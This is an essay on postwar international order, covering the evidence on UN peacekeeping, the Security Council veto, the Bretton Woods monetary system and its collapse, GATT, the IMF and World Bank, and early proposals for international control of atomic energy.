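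American power explains a different part of the peace. Germany and Japan, which had attacked many of their neighbours, became American allies and hosted American troops, so their neighbours had less reason to fear them and they had less reason to rearm on their own. Braumoeller argued that an international order of this kind reduces war among its members but can increase conflict with a rival order, which is a fair description of the Cold War.

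Trade seems a weaker explanation for the absence of another world war. The European powers traded heavily with one another and still went to war in 1914, while the United States and the Soviet Union traded very little and never fought a general war. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examined an earlier study that had found a link between trade and peace using lesser armed disputes as its outcome. The link disappeared when the outcome was full-scale war.

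The last candidate is the norm against conquest, the expectation that states will not take territory by force and that other states will refuse to recognise such gains. The norm can't be fully separated from the UN, because the Charter contains it. But governments had already renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which did not stop Japan from seizing Manchuria or Italy from conquering Abyssinia. The norm had more force after Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, when a coalition with the Security Council's approval drove Iraqi forces out. Russia's annexations in Ukraine show that a great power can still break the norm, though most governments have refused to recognise them.

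The UN's own contribution is easiest to see in particular crises. During the Suez crisis of 1956, American financial pressure did most to make Britain and France give up their invasion of Egypt, but the General Assembly's new peacekeeping force gave them a less humiliating way to leave. In the Cuban missile crisis, the acting secretary-general, U Thant, passed proposals between Kennedy and Khrushchev and publicly asked both to hold back, so each could agree to a UN request without seeming to give in to the other. Korea is evidence on the other side. The closest thing to a great-power war since 1945 was fought there, between China and an American-led army under the UN flag.

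Nuclear weapons, American alliances and the UN all appeared within a few years of each other, and there is only one postwar history, so no statistical method can separate their effects. Nuclear weapons and the alliances probably mattered more, since they changed what a great power could gain by attacking, whereas the UN Charter let those powers block any action against themselves. The UN may still have helped in the worst crises, when leaders who wanted a way out needed someone else to offer one.

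### Does peacekeeping work?

The evidence that the UN helps keep the peace is much stronger for smaller wars. Peacekeeping, which the Charter does not mention, developed after the plan for a standing UN force collapsed. Member states lend soldiers and police to monitor a ceasefire or protect civilians, usually with the consent of the warring parties. Since the Cold War, most large missions have gone to civil wars.

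Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013), in *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, compared the number of UN personnel in African conflicts with the number of civilians whom the combatants deliberately killed, month by month from 1991 to 2008. Killings fell as troop and police numbers rose, but increased with the number of unarmed military observers. Blocq (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Peacekeeping during Civil War*, notes that the reduction associated with police was more than ten times as large as the one associated with troops, and that nobody had adequately explained why.

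Hultman, Kathman and Shannon then studied battle deaths in African civil wars from 1992 to 2011. In *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*, they report that fighting between a government and a single rebel group killed almost 22 people a month on average when there were no UN troops, and about six when there were 10,000. A conflict with a UN mission typically had about five active rebel groups, so the difference is about 80 deaths a month. UN police made no difference to these deaths, probably because they mostly work behind the front line.

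The UN chooses where to send peacekeepers, and that choice could bias these comparisons in either direction. Peacekeepers will look less useful than they are if the largest missions go to the worst wars, and more useful if they arrive only once the fighters are tired and ready to let them in. The finding about observers may be an example of this bias. Observers might make killing worse, but governments may also send observers to places where they are unwilling to risk troops.

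Hultman and colleagues deal with this in their 2013 study by following conflicts over time and adjusting for other influences on the violence. That is better than comparing countries with and without peacekeepers, but it can't rule out an unmeasured cause, such as secret talks that both reduce the killing and persuade the parties to admit a mission.

*The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020; in print 2021) reviews several dozen studies. Lise Howard summarised them at a public event, transcribed in Brookings' *The Future of Peacekeeping in Africa* (2021). The fourteen studies on protecting civilians agreed on the direction of the effect, although the research teams used different data, measures and statistical controls. When asked for the average size of the effect, Howard declined to guess because every study had a different number.

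The review responds to the problem of selection mainly by pointing to this agreement among the studies. The agreement is reassuring because a mistake in one dataset is unlikely to recur in all the others. But if most of the studies share a bias, adding more like them doesn't remove it.

Two studies in the review's bibliography address selection more directly. Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti (2008) matched wars where the UN had intervened with similar wars where it had not. They found that missions made peace last longer after a war had ended, but had no detectable effect on wars still under way. Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek (2020) came closer to an experiment by using the rotation of African states on the Security Council. States on the Council can steer peacekeepers towards the conflicts they care about. The timing of their turns has little to do with how violent a war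 is, so the additional peacekeepers are nearly random. These additional peacekeepers also reduced civilian deaths.

The evidence for UN peacekeeping is probably strongest where a peace already exists. Page Fortna studied 60 civil wars that reached a ceasefire between 1989 and 2000, about half of them with UN peacekeepers. According to Columbia Magazine, Fortna found that the peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed fighting within five years by 50 to 80%, after accounting for differences such as the length of the war.

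Howard also counted 16 completed missions since the Cold War and judged that 11 had carried out most of their mandate. This is a respectable record, although we don't know how many of those countries would have recovered anyway. Some missions have done terrible harm. Peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed close to 10,000 people, and sexual abuse by peacekeepers remains a serious problem. In Rwanda and at Srebrenica, small and lightly armed UN forces failed to stop genocide.

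Still, so many studies are unlikely to be wrong about the direction of the effect, and the UN has very probably saved many lives in civil wars. Peacekeeping is less directly connected to preventing a world war. Howard says that peacekeepers also make wars less likely to spread across borders, and a contained war gives outside powers fewer reasons to join in. But the UN sends peacekeepers to countries that can't keep them out, which excludes the great powers.

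### When a permanent member is involved

The Security Council has acted most forcefully when no permanent member blocked it. It could call for the defence of South Korea in June 1950 because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. In November 1990 it authorised force against Iraq, with the Soviet Union voting in favour and China abstaining.

The Security Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member or authorised force against one. Britain and France vetoed resolutions on their own attack on Egypt in 1956. The Soviet Union did the same over Hungary a few days later, over Czechoslovakia in 1968 and over Afghanistan in 1980. The United States did so over Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine the day after the invasion began. A rule agreed at Yalta requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes, but it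 has made little difference because governments seldom insist on it.

Permanent members also use the veto to protect their allies. The United States has repeatedly vetoed resolutions critical of Israel, and Russia, often joined by China, has vetoed many on the Syrian civil war. Britain and France have not used the veto since 1989.

The founders accepted deadlocks like these to avoid a war between great powers, and the veto may have helped to prevent one over Hungary. The deadlocks have harmed people in the countries that great powers or their allies attack, who can expect little from the Council beyond debate.

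Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to discuss each Security Council veto, though it can't overturn them. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes one such meeting, on 1 October 2026. Recent vetoes had blocked several resolutions for a ceasefire in Gaza, as well as attempts to end the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February. In the latest, on 17 September, Russia and China stopped the Council from extending the work of a panel that monitored sanctions on Iran. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that eleven of the fifteen members voted for the extension. Russia argued that the panel's legal basis had expired a year earlier, while Western diplomats accused Russia and China of shielding Iran.

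Six weeks later the Council deadlocked over Western Sahara, which Morocco annexed in 1975 and where UN peacekeepers had monitored a ceasefire since 1991. On 30 October, Russia vetoed an American draft that backed Moroccan sovereignty and would have closed the mission the following April. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then received only three votes, with eleven abstentions (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). Either draft would have kept the peacekeepers there into 2027, but with both defeated, their mandate was due to run out the next day.

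## What did the Bretton Woods institutions take from the Depression, and did they work?

While other officials planned the United Nations, economists at the British and American treasuries planned how countries would pay each other after the war. They had the Depression in mind, which many people also blamed for the war. Hansard's *International Clearing Union* records a speaker in the House of Lords in May 1943 who described how the market value of a large British company had fallen from £84 million to £18 million, and who said that "those follies led up to the present war."

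### What the planners thought had gone wrong

Ragnar Nurkse, an economist at the League of Nations, described the planners' diagnosis most fully in *International Currency Experience* (1944), which came out too late to influence the first drafts. Bordo (1993), in *The Bretton Woods International Monetary System*, treats Nurkse's book largely as a record of what the planners already believed.

Most countries rejoined the gold standard in the mid-1920s, and each government fixed the price of its currency in gold. Because gold was scarce, many central banks also held pounds and dollars as reserves. The burden of keeping the system in balance fell on countries that were losing gold, which eventually had to cut spending at home. The United States and France took in gold but didn't let it raise their domestic spending. In September 1931, holders of pounds rushed to change them into gold, and Britain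 gave up the gold standard.

Many other countries then devalued too. Devaluation makes a country's exports cheaper and its imports more expensive, so it can create jobs at home at the expense of trading partners. Economists called this a "beggar-thy-neighbour" policy. The planners believed that these devaluations, and the speculation around them, had driven governments to impose tariffs and exchange controls, which limit purchases of foreign currency. Germany went further and made a series of discriminatory deals with individual trading partners.

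Nurkse didn't think governments could leave exchange rates to the market either. His main evidence was the French franc between 1922 and 1926. As it fell, speculators expected it to fall further and sold, while importers hurried to buy foreign goods before prices rose. He wanted governments to fix exchange rates by agreement, change them only when an imbalance was lasting, and control speculative flows of money. He was more careful about devaluation than many who shared his conclusions, noting that world trade had sometimes grown when a government devalued and also expanded its money supply.

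### Keynes's union and White's fund

John Maynard Keynes, the economist who led the British planning, proposed a bank for central banks. *Proposals for an International Clearing Union* (Keynes, 1942) gives each country an account in a new international currency called bancor. A country that imports more than it exports runs an overdraft, and the countries that sold it the goods hold matching credits. The union needs no money of its own, because credits can only move between members' accounts.

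Keynes wanted countries with surpluses to share the work of restoring balance. Under his proposed clearing union, each country would have a quota, based on its trade before the war, that limited how much it could overdraw. Whether in debt or in credit, it would pay 1% a year on the part of its balance above a quarter of its quota and another 1% on the part above half. A country with a quota of $400 million and a credit of $300 million would therefore pay $3 million a year, which is rather mild pressure. A large creditor would also have to discuss remedies, such as cutting tariffs or raising wages, with the union's board, but it could refuse them all. The board could require a large debtor to devalue or hand over gold.

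Harry Dexter White, Keynes's counterpart at the US Treasury, proposed a fund into which members would pay gold and their own currencies. A country in deficit would use its own currency to buy the foreign currency it needed.

| | Keynes's union | White's fund | Agreed in 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total credit | $25–30 billion | $5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Source of credit | Overdrafts in bancor | Members' gold and currencies | Members' gold and currencies |
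| Who must adjust | Mostly debtors, with charges on creditors too | Mostly debtors | Mostly debtors |
| Basis of voting power | Pre-war trade | Gold, national income and balance of payments | A quota reflecting economic size |

Each plan gave its author's country a strong position. A New York Times report reprinted in the Greymouth Evening Star's *Post-War Trade* (1943) noted that Britain traded about $9 billion of goods in 1938 and the United States $6 billion, so votes based on trade would favour Britain. White's formula, as The Spectator (1943) described it, counted gold and national income, and the Americans had far more of both.

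The Americans objected most to the size of Keynes's proposed clearing union. Everyone expected the United States to run the largest surplus after the war, and under the union it might have had to accept up to $26 billion in bancor for its exports. Under a fund, it would have risked only what it had paid in. The type of institution seems to have mattered less. A paper in the files of the Federal Reserve's chairman, *International Adjustment of Exchange Rates*, recommended that the United States support either a fund or a clearing union.

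White's plan largely won because the United States would provide most of the usable money and Britain expected to borrow it. Britain still got much of what it wanted. Governments could control capital flows, keep exchange controls for a transition period, and change their exchange rates more freely than White had first offered. Britain also feared that a large American surplus would drain the world of dollars. The scarce currency clause, which White had accepted in his final draft, let the Fund ration a currency that was running out and allowed members to restrict purchases made in that currency. The Fund has never used the clause, even during the severe dollar shortage of the late 1940s.

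Keynes doubted that governments would ever work out a comprehensive scheme except through "a single act of creation" in the hopeful period after victory. He also wanted Britain and the United States to write the rules first, to avoid the "delays and confused counsels of an international conference". The conference still took place, but the two treasuries had agreed on most of the text before the delegates arrived.

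### The system agreed in 1944

The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945) required every member to declare a par value, an official exchange rate in gold or US dollars that it agreed to defend. Its currency could trade no more than 1% above or below par. With the pound at $2.80, the permitted range was about $2.77 to $2.83. If the pound fell towards $2.77, the Bank of England had to buy pounds with its dollar reserves.

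The United States tied the dollar to gold by selling gold to foreign governments and central banks at $35 an ounce, the price Roosevelt had set in 1934. Other countries kept their currencies steady against the dollar.

A member could change its par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the Articles never defined. The Fund could object only if the member's changes added up to more than 10% of the original par value, and even then it had to agree if it was satisfied that the change was necessary. The founders wanted to combine the steadiness of the gold standard with enough flexibility for governments to protect employment.

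Each member also had a quota, which determined its contribution, its votes and how much it could borrow. It normally paid a quarter of the quota in gold and the rest in its own currency. It could then buy foreign currency worth up to a quarter of its quota each year, until the Fund's holdings of its currency reached twice the quota. Since the Fund started with three-quarters of the quota in that currency, a member could borrow 125% of its quota over five years.

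The conference also founded the World Bank. The text in the *Bretton Woods Agreement Act* set the Bank's authorised capital at $10 billion and limited membership to members of the Fund. Governments paid in a fifth of the capital and guaranteed the rest, so the Bank could borrow cheaply from private investors and lend the money for projects such as dams and roads.

### How Britain borrowed and then devalued

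In October 1964 a new Labour government under Harold Wilson took office with a large trade deficit and falling reserves. It refused to devalue the pound straight away. In November the Fund and a group of rich countries assembled $4 billion in credit for the government.

Britain's quota was then $1.95 billion, which normally limited its borrowing to about $490 million a year and $2.4 billion in total. The Fund had to waive the annual limit for Britain to draw $1 billion in December 1964. Britain drew another $1.4 billion in May 1965, which took it almost to the total limit.

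The government used the time to try nearly every alternative to devaluation. It had already taxed imports. It then restricted investment abroad and, in July 1966, cut spending severely. Unemployment rose, the government relaxed its policies in early 1967, and the deficit grew again. The closure of the Suez Canal and a dock strike made matters worse. After another $3 billion rescue failed to stop the selling, Britain devalued the pound from $2.80 to $2.40 on 18 November 1967.

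A British machine priced at £1,000 now cost an American buyer $2,400 instead of $2,800, and an American machine priced at $2,800 cost a British buyer £1,167 instead of £1,000. British trade did not return to surplus until 1969. Devaluing did not shrink Britain's debt to the Fund, because Britain had to pay in extra pounds to restore the gold value of the Fund's holdings.

The three-year delay exposed a fault that Bordo traces to Britain's previous devaluation, in 1949. A government could change its par value only when the imbalance was fundamental, so it waited until it was sure of that, by which time speculators could see it too. Someone who sold £1 million just before the 1967 devaluation could buy back £1.167 million just after it. If the government had not devalued, the speculator would have lost little more than interest. Governments put off devaluation even longer because they saw it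 as a humiliation. Harry Johnson, an economist at the time, thought that if Britain had devalued in 1964, there might have been no attack on the dollar in 1968.

### Was the diagnosis right?

Forty years after Bretton Woods, Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, compared ten European countries. They looked at how far each currency had fallen against gold between 1929 and 1935, and how far industrial output had recovered. The line that best fitted their data was

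output = 153.9 − 0.69 × gold value of the currency,

with both measured as percentages of their 1929 level. France still had its old gold parity, a value of 100, and for such a country the line gives an output of 85. The pound had fallen to 59, which gives 113. So the countries that left gold early had generally passed their old level of output by 1935, while those that stayed had not got back to it.

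Ten countries are a small sample, but the mechanism makes sense. In the countries that devalued, exports rose, and prices rose relative to wages, so hiring became more profitable. Their central banks no longer had to defend a gold price and could cut interest rates. Eichengreen and Sachs considered whether recovery might have caused devaluation. They thought this unlikely, because devaluation came first in every case and because a country's attachment to gold depended mostly on its experience in the 1920s.

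France is the saddest example. It had suffered badly from inflation and a collapsing franc between 1922 and 1926, and because of that experience its politicians and public would not consider devaluation until 1936. As a result, France stayed in the next monetary crisis years longer than necessary.

The planners were partly right that devaluation harmed neighbours. The countries that devalued gained gold, which in Eichengreen and Sachs's model means that other countries lost out. Bordo cites their article, *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, as strong evidence against the beggar-thy-neighbour story, but the abstract of its 1985 version reports that individual devaluations hurt other countries.

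Eichengreen and Sachs disagree with the planners mainly about the remedy. If every country had devalued together, none would have gained an advantage in trade. But each central bank's gold would have been worth more in its own currency, so all of them could have issued more money and cut interest rates. Eichengreen and Sachs conclude that wider, coordinated devaluation would have ended the Depression sooner. If every country raises tariffs, by contrast, everyone is likely to end up poorer.

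The planners also seem to have misunderstood what caused the tariffs. Eichengreen and Irwin (2009), in *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression*, found that countries that stayed on gold made more use of tariffs, import quotas and exchange controls than countries that left it. They had ruled out devaluing their currencies, so they restricted imports directly. In these cases, the fixed exchange rate encouraged protection.

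The planners' dislike of unstable currencies still has some merit. According to *Relaxing the External Constraint*, depreciation was necessary for recovery when governments were not coordinating their policies, but it also made exchange rates more variable and harder to predict. The case against speculators looks weaker. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that they had usually anticipated changes that government policy would have forced anyway, and Eichengreen later found no evidence that speculation had destabilised the franc.

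A catastrophe can therefore convince almost everyone that something must change without showing them what caused it. In 1944 people could see that currencies had fallen and trade had collapsed in the same few years, but economists took decades to work out how the two were related. This case fits Jack Levy's definition of learning, which does not require the new beliefs to be true.

The misreading did less damage than it might have. The gold standard's worst fault was that it forced governments to deflate in a slump, and Bretton Woods eased that pressure by giving them credit, capital controls and a legal way to devalue. The founders arrived at a fairly good remedy partly because they also cared about unemployment. But their fear of devaluation persisted at the Fund, which opposed floating exchange rates throughout the 1960s and accepted even limited flexibility only in 1970, when the system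 was close to collapse.

### Growth and stability under par values

The system took much longer to start than its founders expected. Europe needed American food and machinery but had few dollars to pay for them. In July 1947, as a condition of an American loan, Britain made the pound convertible, meaning that foreigners who earned pounds through trade could change them into dollars. They did so so quickly that Britain lost $1 billion of reserves within a month and suspended convertibility in August.

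The Fund was too small to solve this problem, and its founders had not designed it for postwar reconstruction. The United States provided about $13 billion through the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1952. A separate European Payments Union, founded in 1950, let countries settle their debts through a central account, much as Keynes had proposed. The additional credit under Keynes's original plan would have exceeded all Marshall aid, though Bordo thinks so much credit would probably have caused more inflation.

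The Fund also had trouble enforcing its rules. It barred France from borrowing after France changed its exchange rates without authorisation in 1948, but France was receiving Marshall aid and hardly needed the money. Britain gave the Fund 24 hours' notice before devaluing by 30.5% in 1949. Canada let its currency float in 1950, against the Fund's wishes, and the Canadian dollar stayed fairly steady for the next eleven years.

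The main European currencies became convertible only at the end of December 1958. Bordo compared results under Bretton Woods with those of other periods, using averages for seven large economies: the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan, Canada and Italy. The standard deviations measure how much growth and inflation varied from year to year.

| Period | Growth per person (% a year) | Standard deviation of growth | Inflation (% a year) | Standard deviation of inflation |
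|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold standard, 1881–1913 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Between the wars, 1919–38 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −1.1 | 7.7 |
| Par values before convertibility, 1946–58 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Par values with convertibility, 1959–70 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Floating rates, 1974–89 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 3.3 |

These are the best results of any period, and Schwartz (2000) adds that trade and investment between countries grew as never before. But it is hard to say how much the par values contributed. Growth was almost as fast before 1959, when the system wasn't yet working as intended. Countries rebuilding from a war and adopting American technology would probably have grown quickly under many monetary arrangements. The Fund has a better claim to some credit for the stability after 1959, although Bordo warns that those years may simply have had fewer shocks than other periods. The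 floating period, for example, included two large rises in the price of oil.

At the least, governments did not return to the competitive devaluations of the 1930s, and they gradually removed their controls on payments for trade. These were two of the founders' main aims.

### The Triffin problem and the end of par values

In 1960 the Belgian-born economist Robert Triffin pointed out that the system depended on U.S. payments deficits that would eventually destroy it. World trade was growing faster than the supply of gold, so central banks increasingly held dollars as reserves, which they could build up only if the United States paid out more than it took in. But as foreigners held more dollars, there was less gold behind each one, and they had more reason to ask for gold before others did. If the United States stopped running deficits, the world would be short of reserves and might slide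 into another deflation.

By 1959 foreigners' dollar holdings equaled the American gold stock, and by 1964 the holdings of foreign governments and central banks alone exceeded it. Much the same weakness had brought down the pound in 1931, when too many people held claims on too little gold. Bordo says that Keynes and White had thought hard about which countries should adjust and how much credit there should be, but had paid no attention to the danger of a run on the main reserve currency.

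Governments found ways to put off the crisis. Starting in 1961, eight central banks, including the Federal Reserve, sold gold in London to keep the market price near $35 an ounce. In 1965 France, which resented the dollar's privileged position, began systematically converting its dollars into gold. After the British devaluation of 1967, speculators bet against the dollar, and the central banks lost $3 billion in gold in about four months. In March 1968 they stopped supplying the market and agreed to trade gold at $35 only among themselves.

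Members also created a new reserve asset, the special drawing right (SDR), which a country can exchange for another member's currency. They intended it to end the shortage of reserves that Triffin had predicted. But the negotiations took so long that when the first SDRs appeared in January 1970, the world had too many dollars rather than too few, and the SDRs added to inflation.

American policy had much to do with when the system broke down. From the mid-1960s the government spent heavily on the Vietnam War and social programmes while the Federal Reserve expanded the money supply. Fixed exchange rates spread inflation to Europe and Japan. As Bordo explains in a later paper, those countries began changing their dollars into gold in 1971, and on 15 August President Nixon stopped the exchange. New par values agreed that December did not hold, and the main currencies were floating by March 1973.

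Economists still disagree about whether Triffin's problem or American inflation was the main cause of the collapse. Allan Meltzer thought that raising the price of gold by half could have sustained the system well into the 1970s if the United States had avoided inflation. Bordo accepts that lower inflation would have extended it by several years but thinks a crisis would eventually have come. The system worked as intended for only about twelve years, or nine if it ended with the gold crisis of 1968.

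### The trade organisation that failed

The founders had wanted a third institution to deal with tariffs and other trade barriers. More than fifty governments signed the charter of an International Trade Organization in Havana in March 1948, but it never came into force. In the United States, protectionists thought the charter went too far, while many business groups complained that it had too many exceptions. In 1950, President Truman stopped asking Congress to approve it.

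By then a substitute was in place, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under it, 23 governments had agreed in Geneva in 1947 to cut tariffs on thousands of products straight away. Members promised that a tariff cut offered to one of them would apply to all. They meant to use GATT only until the new organisation was ready, but that organisation never opened. Because GATT was legally just a treaty, it had to borrow its staff from the committee preparing the new organisation.

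GATT was a temporary arrangement, but it lasted 47 years and may have done more for the founders' aims than the par values did. Its members cut average tariffs in the main trading countries from about 22% to under 5% over eight rounds of negotiations. GATT was weaker on farming and textiles, and a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. The World Trade Organization replaced GATT in 1995, removed that right and added a court of appeal. The court stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States would not approve new judges. In 2025 the United States raised its average tariff to the highest level since the 1930s.

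### The Fund and the Bank since 1973

The Fund lost its main job when par values ended, but its members gave it another. Since 1978 the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* have let each country choose its own exchange-rate arrangement, as long as it tells the Fund. The Fund reviews members' policies and lends to countries that can no longer pay their foreign bills. Britain and Italy borrowed from it in the 1970s, but from the Latin American debt crisis of 1982 onwards most borrowers were poorer countries. The loans came with conditions, typically lower government deficits and often privatisation or freer trade.

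Researchers disagree about whether these programmes help. Countries usually go to the Fund when they are already in trouble, so borrowers' poor results don't prove that the programmes harm them. Adam Przeworski and James Vreeland tried to correct for this in 2000 and found that programmes reduced growth while they lasted. Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee reached a similar conclusion in 2005. They used the fact that countries with closer ties to the Fund's leading members get loans more easily, whatever the state of their economies. In 2014, Muhammet Bas and Randall Stone argued that governments with little intention of reforming are especially keen to borrow. Once they allowed for this, they found that programmes raised growth.

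The evidence is somewhat clearer that programmes reduce a country's external deficit, which is closer to the Fund's original purpose. The Fund's forecasts have also been too optimistic. In a 2013 review of its loan to Greece, its staff admitted that the recession had been much deeper than they forecast. Some countries also need help repeatedly. Argentina, the Fund's largest borrower in recent years, has had more than twenty programmes since it joined in 1956.

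The World Bank changed its work even earlier. Its first loan, in 1947, helped to rebuild France, but Marshall aid soon made such lending unnecessary and the Bank turned to developing countries. In 1960 its members added a fund that lends to the poorest countries on very easy terms. The Bank's evaluators find that most of its projects meet their own goals, but it is much harder to show that they make whole economies grow. William Easterly, a former Bank economist, studied the countries that had received the most policy-reform loans from the Fund and the Bank and found little sign of better policies or faster growth. Some projects have also harmed people living nearby. After an independent review criticised its support for the Sardar Sarovar dam in India, which displaced large numbers of villagers, the Bank set up a panel in 1993 to hear complaints.

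In 2026 the Fund and the Bank each have about 190 members. The Fund can lend around $1 trillion, partly because its members increased its resources after the 2008 financial crisis. The United States holds about a sixth of the Fund's votes, enough to block the largest decisions, which need 85% of the vote. Keynes's main worry remains unresolved, since the Fund can press a borrower to change its policies but has little influence over a country with a large surplus.

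## Why did Hiroshima not lead to international control of atomic energy?

The United States bombed Hiroshima six weeks after delegates signed the UN Charter. Almost nobody at the San Francisco conference knew about the bomb, so the Charter does not mention it and was out of date in one important respect before the UN opened.

Governments quickly saw the need for international control. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy, and in January 1946 the General Assembly created it in its first resolution. By the end of that year the UN Atomic Energy Commission was voting on a plan for an international body to own or manage all dangerous atomic activity.

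In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) examine what this episode might suggest about AI and other new technologies. They note that nobody proposed anything so radical for any other weapon in the 1940s. But much less preparation went into international control than had gone into the UN. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to pursue it in 1944, and Churchill thought Bohr was close to "mortal crimes" for discussing the bomb with Soviet citizens. Because the project was secret, only a few people could think about how to govern the weapon, and most of them were busy with the war.

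### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose. Acheson's committee gave the job to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, was chairman. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, taught the others the physics. The other three were business executives. The consultants expected only to list options, but seven weeks later they agreed on a single plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

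Most people's first idea was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check. The consultants started with this idea too, but unanimously gave it up. A country can get the explosive for a bomb by separating out a rare form of uranium, uranium-235, in an enrichment plant, or by making plutonium in a reactor. Both methods also serve civilian purposes, so a government could legally do most of the work for a bomb. Inspectors would have to make sure that none of the material went missing, and to check on individual workers as well as instruments and accounts. The consultants reported an estimate that one large enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors.

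The consultants also doubted that many talented scientists would want to spend their careers as inspectors, looking for other people's bad faith. Yet inspectors would need to know as much as the engineers they were watching. Worse, each government would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start its own secret programme.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, so that nobody could surprise it. Governments and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually build some kinds of power station that ran on fuel leased from the Authority.

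Suppose that a government opens a uranium mine. Under a ban with inspection, the mine is legal, and inspectors have to follow the ore to learn how it is used. Under the consultants' plan, only the Authority may mine uranium, so any other mine is a violation whatever its owner intends. Its opening alone would be what the consultants called a "red light", as would the opening of a reactor or an enrichment plant. A government that cheated would have to hide every step from the mine to the bomb, which the consultants thought impossible because the effort would be so large. The Authority's geologists and engineers would also learn what was happening in each country through their ordinary work.

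Nothing in the plan could stop a country from seizing the Authority's plants on its territory. The consultants admitted that a UN guard would be little more than a token, so they proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world. If one country seized its share, others would have similar facilities within their own borders. The plan would therefore have given governments a warning and a fair start in any arms race, but it could not have prevented one.

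Some of the plan's technical assumptions were wrong. The consultants believed that rich uranium deposits were rare enough for one body to control, but by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be much more abundant (Summerscales, *The Race to Nonproliferation*, 2026). They also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, which would make the fuel useless for bombs until someone removed the added material. Doubts arose immediately. According to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release issued less than two weeks after the plan became public, the army had already called scientists together to examine how much safety denaturing offered. Denaturing does make uranium harder to use in a weapon, but it never became a reliable protection for plutonium.

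The consultants wanted the Authority to take control of raw materials first, and the United States to hand over its knowledge, its plants and finally its bombs in later stages. They did not say when the United States should stop making bombs. They wrote that the order and timing of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. It was reasonable to treat these separately, but it meant that nobody had yet worked on the hardest political question, over which the negotiations were most likely to fail.

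### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He kept the Authority but gave private companies a larger part in mining and refining, and he added punishment for violators. OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, explains that the consultants had deliberately avoided the subject of punishment so as not to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

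Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that nearly reversed the American one.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | An authority owns uranium mines and runs dangerous plants | Much the same, with more room for private companies | A treaty bans making and using atomic weapons |
| Order of steps | Raw materials first, American bombs last, timing left to negotiation | A survey of each country's uranium first, American bombs last | Governments destroy all bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
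| Punishment | Left open | Certain, and free of the veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
| Veto | Left open | Does not protect violators | Applies to all atomic matters |

Much of the argument was about the veto. The Soviet Union had insisted at Yalta on being able to block enforcement against itself, and Baruch was asking it to give up this protection on the most sensitive military subject, in a Council where the United States could usually count on a majority. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the fight over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Council's permission, and no voting rule would help if they were unwilling to do so, as the League's members had been over Abyssinia.

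The order of the steps mattered more. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Baruch doesn't deserve all the blame for this, since the consultants had also put raw materials first and bombs last. Their plan was also risky for the United States, because Acheson's committee estimated that the information disclosed during the talks alone might shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

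According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Baruch guaranteed that the United States would eliminate its entire stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. Soviet leaders would have had to trust that promise for years, while American factories could go on making bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required at least as much trust from the Americans, who would have destroyed their bombs within months with no reliable way to find out whether anyone else was building them.

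The Soviet position softened a little in the autumn of 1946. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center and written by David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes this change using documents from Stalin's papers. In October, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who was advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November, Stalin let his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, propose special inspection bodies within the "Security Council system", where the Soviet Union had a veto.

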